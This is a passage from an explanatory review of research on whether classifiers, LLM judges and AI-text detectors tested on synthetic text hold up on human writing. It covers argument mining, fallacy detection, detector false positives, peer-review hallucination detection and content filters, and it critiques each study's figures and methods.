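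A person who followed one dataset's rules perfectly would therefore lose points on another. Nobody knows how many, because Feger and colleagues didn't have people relabel sentences from one dataset under the rules of another. Relabelling would show the highest score to expect on each transfer, and only a shortfall below that score would count against the model.

The errors are consistent with some disagreement over labels. On average, the four models recognised 74% of the sentences without an argument but only 56% of those with one, as calculated from the researchers' figures. One would expect a model that had learned a narrow definition to miss many arguments of other kinds.

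But differences in definition don't fully explain the scores. Scores on the computer graphics dataset fell by 0.25, even though its labels mark claims, as do those in ten of the 16 training datasets. Models trained on UKP, where the labels mark evidence or reasoning, scored above 0.75 on both medical abstracts and Wikipedia, where the labels mark claims. Topic, genre and definition change together between most of these datasets, so the matrix can't separate their effects.

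People wrote all of these sentences, so the study doesn't measure transfer from synthetic arguments to human ones. It does show that human arguments don't all come from one distribution, so a test on "human text" means little unless the tester specifies who wrote the text and what rules the labellers followed.

### From ChatGPT's essays to students' essays

An early experiment directly tested transfer from synthetic arguments. For *Assessing Good, Bad and Ugly Arguments Generated by ChatGPT* (2024), Rocha, Silveira and colleagues gave ChatGPT 84 false or contradictory claims, such as that Miles Davis inspired Mozart. For each claim, they asked it to write an essay as a student defending the claim, then another as a professor correcting the student. One annotator marked the argumentative passages in the 168 essays, classified each as a major claim or a premise, and recorded which passages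 supported or attacked others. The researchers called the dataset ArGPT.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ArGPT and tested it on human student essays from the same collection as PE. They also trained a model on the student essays and tested it on ArGPT.

| Task | Trained and tested on ArGPT | Trained on ArGPT, tested on student essays | Trained on student essays, tested on ArGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the argumentative passages (F1) | 77% | 53% | 49% |
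| Major claim or premise (macro F1) | 82% | 76% | 56% |
| Support, attack or no relation (macro F1) | 44% | 34% | 34% |

Rocha and colleagues say that their generated data "relates well to human argumentation". The middle row partly supports this, since the model lost only 6 points on the student essays. For finding passages, though, they support the claim by comparing their model with a RoBERTa that they hadn't fine-tuned, which scored 0%. That comparison shows that training on ChatGPT's essays is better than no training. A model that other researchers had trained on the student essays scored 85%, 32 points higher than the ArGPT model.

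That model had more essays to learn from, so the 32-point difference is not due only to the use of synthetic text. But the ArGPT model also scored 24 points lower than it did on its own collection, and the amount of training data was the same in both tests.

In the bottom row, the ArGPT model's macro F1 of 34% on the student essays may be little better than that of a model that always answers "no relation". Most pairs of passages probably have no relation, and if 93% had none, such a model would have a macro F1 of 32%. The ArGPT model's ordinary F1 on the same test was 93%, which would give a very different impression on its own.

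Labels complicate this experiment too. Rocha and colleagues merged two of the categories in the student essays to match their own, and had their annotator mark every repetition of a major claim separately. The score for finding passages counts a passage as correct only if its start and end match exactly, so small differences in where annotators draw the boundaries lower the score as much as missing the passage. That may partly explain why transfer was poor in both directions.

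### Generated fallacies as extra training data

A more modest use of synthetic examples is to mix them with human ones. Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov (2023) did this for fallacy recognition in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators*. They took five datasets of human-labelled fallacies and used GPT-3.5 to write more examples of the rarer types, up to 100 per type from each dataset. They then fine-tuned T5, with 3 billion parameters, on the human examples alone or with the synthetic ones added.

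Adding the generated examples improved macro F1 on all five datasets. These are the results when each prompt contained one human example, which was usually the best setting:

| Source of the human examples | Human examples only | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Educational websites | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| An online game about arguments | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Propaganda in news articles | 0.36 | 0.52 |
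| News about climate change | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Misinformation about Covid | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The improvement was largest on educational websites, which use textbook fallacies. GPT-3.5 was probably trained on many such pages, so some of its examples may have resembled test items. On climate and Covid texts, the models still performed poorly with the extra data.

When a model was given five human examples and asked for five new ones, its texts were closer to the originals but usually gave no better results. Alhindi and colleagues found that these texts were less varied because they tended to imitate just one of the five examples. Some of the gain may also come simply from having more examples of types that the model had hardly seen, as with the rare classes that Møller and colleagues boosted.

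Alhindi and colleagues never trained on generated examples alone, and they tested only on held-out texts from the same five datasets. They left political debates to future work. Their model also only had to name the type of fallacy in a passage that contained one, whereas the debating-site detector has to decide whether a passage contains a fallacy.

### Larger language models on human arguments

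A large language model can classify arguments from instructions alone, so it doesn't have to learn patterns specific to one training set. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. GPT-4.1 did best. With a few examples in the prompt, it averaged a macro F1 of 0.66 on tasks about an argument's perspective, such as whether it is for or against a proposal, and 0.56 on five reasoning tasks, which included finding fallacies in political debates.

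Judging the quality of arguments was harder. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.48 over nine tasks, such as choosing the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high. Five of the tasks offer only two answers, and random guessing would average about 0.41 across all nine if the classes were balanced. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones on these tasks. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

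Ajjour and colleagues also fine-tuned eight smaller models on all the tasks except the one being tested. For detecting personal attacks in place of arguments (the ad hominem fallacy), the 22-billion-parameter version of Mistral scored 0.89 after training on other tasks and 0.91 after training on that task. Mistral may have had much of this skill already, rather than gaining it from the other tasks, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 without any fine-tuning. Two of the other tasks also came from the same source as the personal attacks, so Mistral was tested on a new task from a collection it had already trained on. For rating how similar two arguments are, Mistral scored 0.47 after training on other tasks and 0.64 after training on that one.

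Low scores on argument quality are partly due to inconsistent human labels. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, compared ratings by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, with ratings by three experts on 304 arguments from online debates. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts was only 0.40. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model was much higher, at 0.73 to 0.99, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

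Agreement between models and experts varied widely depending on which aspect of quality they rated. PaLM 2's highest agreement was 0.71, while GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about whether an argument gave enough support for its conclusion. These figures cover only the arguments on which the human raters were unanimous. For overall quality, the experts were unanimous on 134 arguments, fewer than half of the total, and the excluded arguments were probably harder to rate.

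Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using LLMs as additional raters, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding only one lowered it to 0.37, so the rise with five probably reflects agreement among the PaLM 2 ratings rather than closer agreement with the experts.

In this test, PaLM 2 gave no rating in 23% of cases, mostly because the arguments were offensive or dealt with topics such as pornography. A synthetic test could easily miss this problem, because a generator with similar content rules would have written few such arguments.

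### Judging whole debate speeches

LLM judges have done better on longer texts with more reliable human ratings. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 5. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came from automatic systems no newer than GPT-2, some of which combined human-written arguments. When the researchers replaced one human rater with an LLM, the best models agreed with the other raters about as well as people agreed with one another.

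The stronger judges ranked the speeches much as people did, but scored the synthetic ones lower than people did. Qwen-72B and people both gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, but Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. With a pass mark of 3, it would have failed GPT-2 speeches that the average person passed.

Differences between the sources may also explain some of the agreement in ranking. A judge that gave every expert's speech a 4 and every GPT-2 speech a 1 would rank the whole collection fairly well without assessing any individual argument. A stricter test would measure agreement within the experts' speeches alone.

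Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. All five judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, rated these above the experts' speeches. GPT-4.1 may have written better speeches, or the judges may have been rewarding written polish, since the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings and GPT-4.1's were composed as text. People did not rate the new speeches, and the judges' earlier agreement with people was measured on a collection that contained no similar speeches.

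## What errors appear when the text was written by people?

The only error an AI-text detector can make on human writing is to attribute it to a language model. A content evaluator can wrongly flag human writing, and it can also miss a real mistake or a harmful request.

### False accusations by AI-text detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and a free one, a version of RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained to recognise the output of its early model GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage.

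At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. Pangram's true error rate on passages like these could still be as high as about 0.2%, because a sample of this size can miss rare errors.

These averages depend heavily on one genre. Excerpts from novels published before 2000 make up 1,000 of the passages, and schools and publishers rarely need to check old fiction. The rates for each genre are more useful:

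| Human passages | Average length in words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53% |

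For this table, Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector in each genre. They chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages wrongly flagged. Because they chose it using the same passages on which they measured the errors, the table shows the detectors at their best. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and someone checking new text would have no way of knowing to use those values.

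The commercial detectors generally flagged human writing as AI-generated more often when the texts were short. For Amazon reviews under 50 words, the false-positive rate was 3.0% for GPTZero and 1.9% for Pangram. For restaurant reviews of that length, the rates were 3.3% and 2.5%. Neither detector flagged any news passages under 50 words, but there appear to have been only nine, based on the published error rates.

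The detectors may also have been trained on some of the human passages in this test, which come from public datasets such as Yelp reviews and the novels on Project Gutenberg. The companies don't disclose their training data. Training on these passages, labelled as human, would make a detector's false-positive rate here too low.

### Setting a limit on false accusations

With the 0.5 threshold, Originality.ai flagged only about two human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

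To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas start from the false-positive rate that an institution is willing to accept, which they call a policy cap. For a cap $c$, they look for a threshold $\tau$ that keeps the false-positive rate (FPR) within it, ideally the lowest such threshold:

$$\tau_c = \min\{\tau : \text{FPR}(\tau) \le c\}$$

Raising the threshold further could only make the detector miss more AI text. Once every detector's threshold meets the same cap on the false-positive rate, the best detector is the one with the lowest false-negative rate.

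With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of the AI passages, depending on the generator, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, evidently because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9%.

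The strictest cap in the study, 0.01%, is too strict for a sample of 1,992 passages. One wrongly flagged passage is already 0.05%, the rate reported for Pangram under that cap. The study also used the same passages to set the thresholds and measure the errors. A school using this method should set the threshold on one collection of human essays and check the false-positive rate on another.

Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of the passages, depending on the genre and the model that wrote them, compared with at most 7% before the rewriting. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and Pangram at most 5%. They tested only one humanizer, on its default setting, and expect such results to change as detectors and humanizers adapt to each other.

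### Whose writing gets flagged

A detector that rarely flags human writing on average can still flag one group of writers much more often. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

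Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which detectors flagged them as AI fell to about 12%. So the detectors were more likely to classify an essay as human-written after a language model had edited it.

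The 61% figure describes detectors from early 2023 and shouldn't be used as an estimate for current ones. But the low rates in the Chicago study don't show that the problem has gone away, because Jabarian and Imas didn't report results by the writers' first language. Suppose a tenth of a school's students write in a second language, and a detector flags 10% of their essays but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate would be just 1.45%.

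Professional writers have a different worry, which is that polished prose looks like AI text because language models learned from polished prose. For the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the American writers' organisation put ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Each detector returned the percentage of the text that it judged to be AI-written:

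| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5% | 76% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% |

When the Authors Guild ran polished articles through five detectors, ZeroGPT gave an obituary of Joan Didion an AI score of 66%, but three of the detectors gave the same articles low scores. The high scores therefore look like faults of particular products. This is evidence against the Guild's argument that detectors can't distinguish a skilled human writer from a machine that has learned to imitate one.

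The Authors Guild's test is too small to show that any detector is safe. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such articles would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The test also included no AI text, so a program that always returned 0% would have tied for first place. But ten articles are enough to show that Sidekicker.ai shouldn't be used to accuse anyone.

### Finding real mistakes in peer reviews

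Human writing is a harder test for a detector of false claims, because real mistakes may differ from the ones it trained on. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in peer reviews, the reports researchers write about each other's papers before publication. It defines a hallucination as a claim in a review that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support.

They took human-written reviews from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and had the language model Qwen3-32B rewrite individual sentences to add a specified kind of error, such as a wrong number or an overgeneralisation. They then fine-tuned detectors, including one based on Qwen3-32B, to tell the altered reviews from the originals.

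Some of the labels may be wrong. After each rewrite, a language model checked that the new sentence meant something different from the old one, but the new sentence could still be true. To reduce errors in the original reviews, Lin and colleagues kept only those that a language model judged to agree with the meta-review, a summary of all the reviews of a paper.

A detector trained on altered ICLR reviews caught 85% of the altered NeurIPS reviews and wrongly flagged about 13% of the unaltered ones. The second figure is calculated from the detector's accuracy and recall, assuming that half of the reviews were altered.

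Lin and colleagues then tested the same detector on 1,161 NeurIPS reviews from 2024 that they hadn't altered. Two experts had compared these with the papers, without seeing any detector's verdicts, and found hallucinations in 20 of them. The table also includes language models that Lin and colleagues used without fine-tuning:

| Model | Hallucinated reviews caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Precision |
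|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

With 20 out of 20 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 83% to 100%, so the true rate could be the same as the 85% on synthetic errors. The rise in false alarms, from about 13% to 22%, is better established because it is based on over a thousand reviews.

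An editor who used the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would have to check 272 flagged reviews to find the 20 that contain a hallucination. Precision is low mostly because hallucinations are rare. If half of the reviews had contained one, precision would have been 82% with the same error rates.

Lin and colleagues recommend their fine-tuned detector as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That makes sense if missing a bad review is very harmful. But Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews, and 17 of them were bad. The detector caught three more bad reviews but raised 249 more false alarms. A difference of three out of 20 could be due to chance.

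Fine-tuning on the synthetic data did help both Qwen models. They caught more real hallucinations and raised fewer false alarms, which changing the threshold alone couldn't achieve. But they still did worse than a much stronger model.

### Where the false alarms may come from

Lin and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned detector on a larger set of 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and checked 200 consecutive flags by hand. They confirmed 11 (5.5%), close to the precision in the smaller test. In one case, a reviewer asked why the researchers had set a threshold to 0.5, when the paper gave it as 0.2. In another, a reviewer called the paper's method "intent-coupled" contrastive learning instead of "intent-assisted".

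Lin and colleagues present these cases as evidence that their synthetic errors resemble real ones. However, a detector trained on the synthetic errors selected every case they examined, so they were unlikely to find other kinds of errors. The 20 reviews that the experts found independently are much better evidence.

Some false alarms occurred because reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the paper. The detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer, although the reviewer may have been criticising it.

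The training data may have caused other errors. Qwen3-32B wrote every hallucinated sentence, while the correct sentences came from the original reviews. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing text written by a language model. Reviewers had access to chatbots in 2024, so such a detector might flag a correct review that one of them had polished with ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues could have tested for this by having Qwen3-32B also rewrite some correct sentences without changing their meaning.

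This shortcut can't easily explain the whole result. The detector flagged all 20 reviews with real hallucinations but only 22% of the others. Unless reviewers had used chatbots for nearly all of those 20, the detector must have learned something about errors as well.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the detector depended on Qwen3-32B's style by having two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, insert the errors into the test reviews. On NeurIPS reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.88 with Mistral's errors and rose to 0.92 with Llama's. On ICLR reviews, it changed by about 0.01 or less.

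They conclude that the detector responds to meaning and not to superficial features. The results suggest that it doesn't need Qwen's particular style. But all three generators worked from the same list of error types and put machine-written sentences into human reviews, so a detector that relied on either of these shared features would still have passed. The test with new generators also didn't reveal that false alarms would become more common on real reviews.

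### Harmful requests from people and from a generator

In content moderation, at least one comparison found only a small gap in detection rates between human and synthetic text. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested content filters on 1,100 harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*. They wrote about 300 by hand, took about 420 from existing datasets and generated 380 with a language model. Of the 24 filters compared, 20 detected the synthetic prompts slightly more often than the other prompts. The median gap was 2.8 percentage points.

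Some of that gap may be due to topic. Waibl and colleagues avoided writing prompts about harm to children by hand and generated more of them instead, and filters tend to catch these prompts. They also generated extra prompts in the category that was hardest for filters to detect. Based on the average detection rate for each topic, the difference in topic mix alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.8 points if the comparison pooled all the prompts.

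The way Waibl and colleagues prepared the prompts probably also kept the gap small. They had a second model paraphrase the synthetic prompts to hide the first one's style, and they excluded borderline prompts from every source. The result shows that filters handle clear-cut harmful prompts about equally well whatever their source. It gives little evidence of how they would handle ordinary messages, because real users often ask for harmful things in vague or indirect ways.

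### How to obtain human text for a test

The easiest way to make sure that people wrote a text is to use old text. Anything written since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 may contain machine-written passages. Jabarian and Imas used text from before 2020, which is safer because language models could already write fluent paragraphs by 2020.

Testers need to know when someone wrote the text, which may differ from the date in a dataset. One sample news article in the appendix to Jabarian and Imas's paper is dated 2014 but reports on the aftermath of the Dakota Access Pipeline protests, which began in 2016. The mistake is harmless there because the article still predates 2020. The same mistake in a collection with a 2022 cut-off could let in machine-written text. Testers can compare a sample of texts with dated copies in a web archive or in print, and check whether the events mentioned in each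 text fit its date.

Testers should also look for duplicates and damaged text. Jabarian and Imas started with 200 restaurant reviews and found that only 100 were unique. Some of the novels in their dataset contain no full stops, which could make them unusually easy to tell from the AI versions.

Detectors are more likely to have trained on old text, which also doesn't cover current topics or ways of writing. For newer text, testers can have people write under supervision without access to a chatbot, or ask for a document's draft history. Paying people to write doesn't ensure that they write without a model. The writers Yeh and colleagues hired for *CoCoLoFa*, for example, had a language model available while they wrote their comments.

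Machine assistance matters most in tests of AI-text detectors, where the tester must decide beforehand whether an essay with AI-corrected grammar counts as human. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict cap on false positives in schools partly because it would make a detector less likely to flag such essays. The 2024 NeurIPS reviews are still a valid test of error detection, even though people may not have written every sentence.

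The texts should also cover the genres and writers that the model will be used on, with enough from each to report separate error rates. The team with the debating-site detector could combine student essays from before November 2022 with new ones written in class. If the team records each student's age and first language, it can check whether the detector wrongly flags sound essays more often when the writer is younger or is writing in a second language.

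## Do AI-text detectors recognise models they were not trained on?

Companies release new language models every few months, so a detector soon has to classify text from models that didn't exist when it was trained. When several groups tested this in 2026, some detectors missed almost none of a new model's texts and others missed nearly a quarter. Changing the kind of text or the prompt often affected detection as much as changing the model.

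### Three ways to test on a new generator

The simplest design is to train a detector on the output of one generator and test it on the output of others. Repeating this for each of five generators gives a five-by-five table. The diagonal shows how well each detector does on the generator it was trained on, and the other 20 cells show how well it transfers.

Another design is to train the detector on every model family except one, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. This is closer to practice, because serious detectors are usually trained on many generators. It shows whether the detector has learned anything the families have in common.

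Researchers can also test a finished detector on text from models released later, so the detector cannot have been trained on those models' output. The other two designs can only imitate this situation with models that already exist.

Whatever the design, the human texts should stay the same when the generator changes. If they change too, a lower score may come from false alarms on the new human texts. A test with no human text measures only missed AI text, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score.

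A new version of a model the detector was trained on is usually a weaker test than a model from another family. A company tends to build its next model from similar data with similar methods, so the detector may recognise the new version only because it writes like the old one. Modarres and colleagues found that models within the Llama family were harder to tell apart than models from different families.

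But models in the same family don't always write alike. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained simple classifiers on one open model's answers and tested them on another's. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.941 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model of the same generation. One trained on Llama-2-13B scored 0.992 on that model's own answers but 0.818 on those of Llama-3.1-8B, from a later generation. Although both pairs are within a family, 0.941 and 0.818 are the highest and lowest scores they report for this type of classifier on another model's text. Testing a detector on a new size of the same model is therefore a very weak test, while a new generation can be about as hard to detect as a new family.

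### Five unseen open models

Baidya and colleagues used two question-and-answer datasets in the main part of their study. HC3 has 23,363 questions, each with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT. ELI5 has 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with answers by people and by Mistral-7B, a small open model.

Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer of similar length (within 20% by word count) to keep the detectors from relying on length. After this matching, length alone is little help in telling human answers from AI ones, although their formatting can still differ.

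In one study, five small language models were trained as detectors on HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. Five other open models then each answered 200 questions from HC3 and 200 from ELI5. On HC3 questions, the RoBERTa detector had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 for every new model, compared with 0.999 for ChatGPT. On ELI5 questions, its AUROC fell to 0.858 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the DeBERTa detector's AUROCs were between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing.

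Baidya and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse on a new domain than on a new model. The figures support the part about new models, but "domain" may be the wrong word. About 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the two datasets can't differ much in their topics or the people answering.

On the full ELI5 test set, DeBERTa was right only 57% of the time even though it caught nearly all of Mistral's answers, so it must have flagged about 85% of the human answers as AI-written. By the same calculation, RoBERTa flagged about 41%. These errors suggest that the human answers in ELI5 differ from those in HC3, perhaps in a detail of how the datasets were prepared, such as spacing or punctuation. Judged only by how many AI answers they caught, the detectors would have seemed to transfer almost perfectly.

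Baidya and colleagues also found that detectors tended to do worse, not better, on new models whose text was more like ChatGPT's. The two Qwen models were the most similar to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in performance. Baidya and colleagues suggest that text which is similar but not identical to ChatGPT's is harder for detectors to classify. The evidence is thin, because only one of their six correlations was statistically significant and they tested just five new models.

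### Detectors that need no training texts

Some detectors avoid the problem of unseen generators by not training on any. They use perplexity, which measures how badly a reference language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the reference model gave the $i$-th token, based on the tokens before it. Predictable text has low perplexity. With the smallest GPT-2 as the reference model, median perplexity was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's in HC3, and 40 for human answers and 18 for Mistral's in ELI5.

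Baidya and colleagues call this a reversal because they regard high perplexity as the more intuitive sign of a machine. A detector built on that assumption would do much worse than chance. When they treated low perplexity as the sign of AI, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on the reference model and dataset. However, the early 2023 detectors that flagged many essays by non-native speakers already treated low perplexity as a sign of AI.

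The ranking worked about equally well for both generators, but Mistral's median was well above ChatGPT's, so the best threshold for one may not suit the other.

Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a person or a machine wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini scored an AUROC of 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5, lower than the trained detectors scored on their own datasets. Mistral-7B scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Llama-2-13B also scored as low as 0.36 at first, but rose to 0.81 after Baidya and colleagues changed how they asked the question and corrected for its tendency to answer "no". Their conclusion that a model can't reliably recognise its own text is therefore too strong.

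Finally, they had Qwen2.5-1.5B rewrite 200 of ChatGPT's answers from each dataset, which in effect adds a second generator. They report that light rewriting never made detection harder, but in their results DistilBERT's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951. The other detectors' AUROC rose slightly, perhaps because the rewriting added traces of Qwen. A second, heavier rewrite lowered DistilBERT's AUROC to 0.857, but RoBERTa's fell only from 0.990 to 0.962.

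### Leaving out one family at a time

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models from seven families on ten kinds of text. Each model continued a human text from its first 30 words. The detector was a simple classifier that used 284 measurable language features, such as the number of different words in a text.

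The table compares the macro F1 scores of detectors trained on a single family with those of detectors trained on the other six. Both are tested on that single family.

| Family tested | Models in the family | Trained on this family | Trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9 | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.555 | 0.610 |
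| BigScience | 3 | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 |

Average macro F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.624 on the unseen model family. But average AUROC fell only from 0.985 to 0.957, so the detectors still nearly always ranked that family's texts above the human ones. El Attar and colleagues explain that F1 fell because the scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

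The scores in the last column also rise with the number of models in each family. This is probably mainly because macro F1 depends on the mix of human and AI texts, rather than because families with more models are easier to recognise. Each test seems to have used the same human texts, while families with fewer models supplied fewer AI texts. Suppose a detector caught 97% of the AI texts from every family and wrongly flagged a third of the 28,741 human test texts. If each model had supplied the same number of texts, macro F1 would be about 0.72 for a family of nine models and 0.55 for a family of two. These scores are close to those in the table, even though the detector would recognise both families equally well.

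The first column isn't an ideal baseline either, because those detectors trained on one family while the others trained on six. A detector trained on all seven families and tested on each in turn would show more clearly how much leaving a family out weakens detection. Text from unseen families remained distinguishable from human writing, but the threshold needed resetting. A user could reset it with human texts alone, by choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms under a cap.

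### An old and a new OpenAI model on the same texts

El Attar and colleagues also trained a detector on all 30 models and tested it on GPT-4 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. Both wrote counterparts to the same human texts, from four sources that were absent from the training data. These are the AUROCs:

| Source of the human texts | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.999 | 1.000 |
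| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.985 | 0.874 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 0.984 | 0.874 |
| Conversational text (DialogSum) | 0.828 | 0.758 |
| All four together | 0.923 | 0.843 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, was harder to detect in three of the four sources, even though the detector's training data included text from three older OpenAI models.

Macro F1 varied more with the kind of text than with the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 0.99 on news and 0.44 on conversational text, while the largest difference between the two models on any one source was about 0.09.

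Three features that measure vocabulary richness transferred best. A detector that used only these had a macro F1 of 0.894 on the new models and sources, compared with 0.811 for one that used all 284 features. Many of the other features had apparently captured quirks of the training data. One of the three is hard to use in practice because it counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the test collection. Its value therefore depends on the other texts in the collection, and a teacher checking a single essay has no such collection.

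### Two detectors that fail on different models

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on later models in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained detectors on two public datasets from 2025, PAN CLEF and COLING, using 30 language features such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, and GPT-4o wrote much of its AI text. COLING is far larger and covers more generators and kinds of text.

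They took the best detector for each dataset and tested it on text from three models released after both datasets were complete. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed:

| Generator | Texts | Best PAN CLEF detector | Best COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each evaded one detector but were easy for the other to identify, so neither model is simply hard to detect. A developer who tested the PAN CLEF detector only on DeepSeek and Gemini would have believed that it worked on new models in general.

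The PAN CLEF detector did much worse on GPT-5.2 than on held-out PAN CLEF texts, where it missed 2.0% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the human ones. Its failure on GPT-5.2 is convincing because it worked reasonably well on the held-out texts.

The COLING detector's low miss rates are much weaker evidence that it recognises new models, because it labels most text as AI. The test on new models contained no human text, but in a separate analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). Pudasaini and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for it on COLING, but flagging every one of those 10,000 texts as AI would give an F1 of 0.77 for the AI class.

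The problem was partly that this detector relied most on the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged, while the human texts it recognised had a median of 17. It had largely learned to treat a single block of text as a sign of AI, but a generator or its user can add paragraph breaks without changing a sentence. Gemini's answers may have had more paragraphs than the others, but Pudasaini and colleagues didn't report whether they did.

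They also found that the score on familiar data was a poor guide to choosing a detector. Of the four types of classifier they trained on COLING, logistic regression had the lowest F1 there (0.755) and the highest on PAN CLEF (0.828).

### The same models with a different prompt

In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a test of the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The test changed the prompt and kept the generators the same.

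The human part of the test has 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known authors. The passages are split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All date from before 2022, and a coding agent checked each one against an archived copy of the source.

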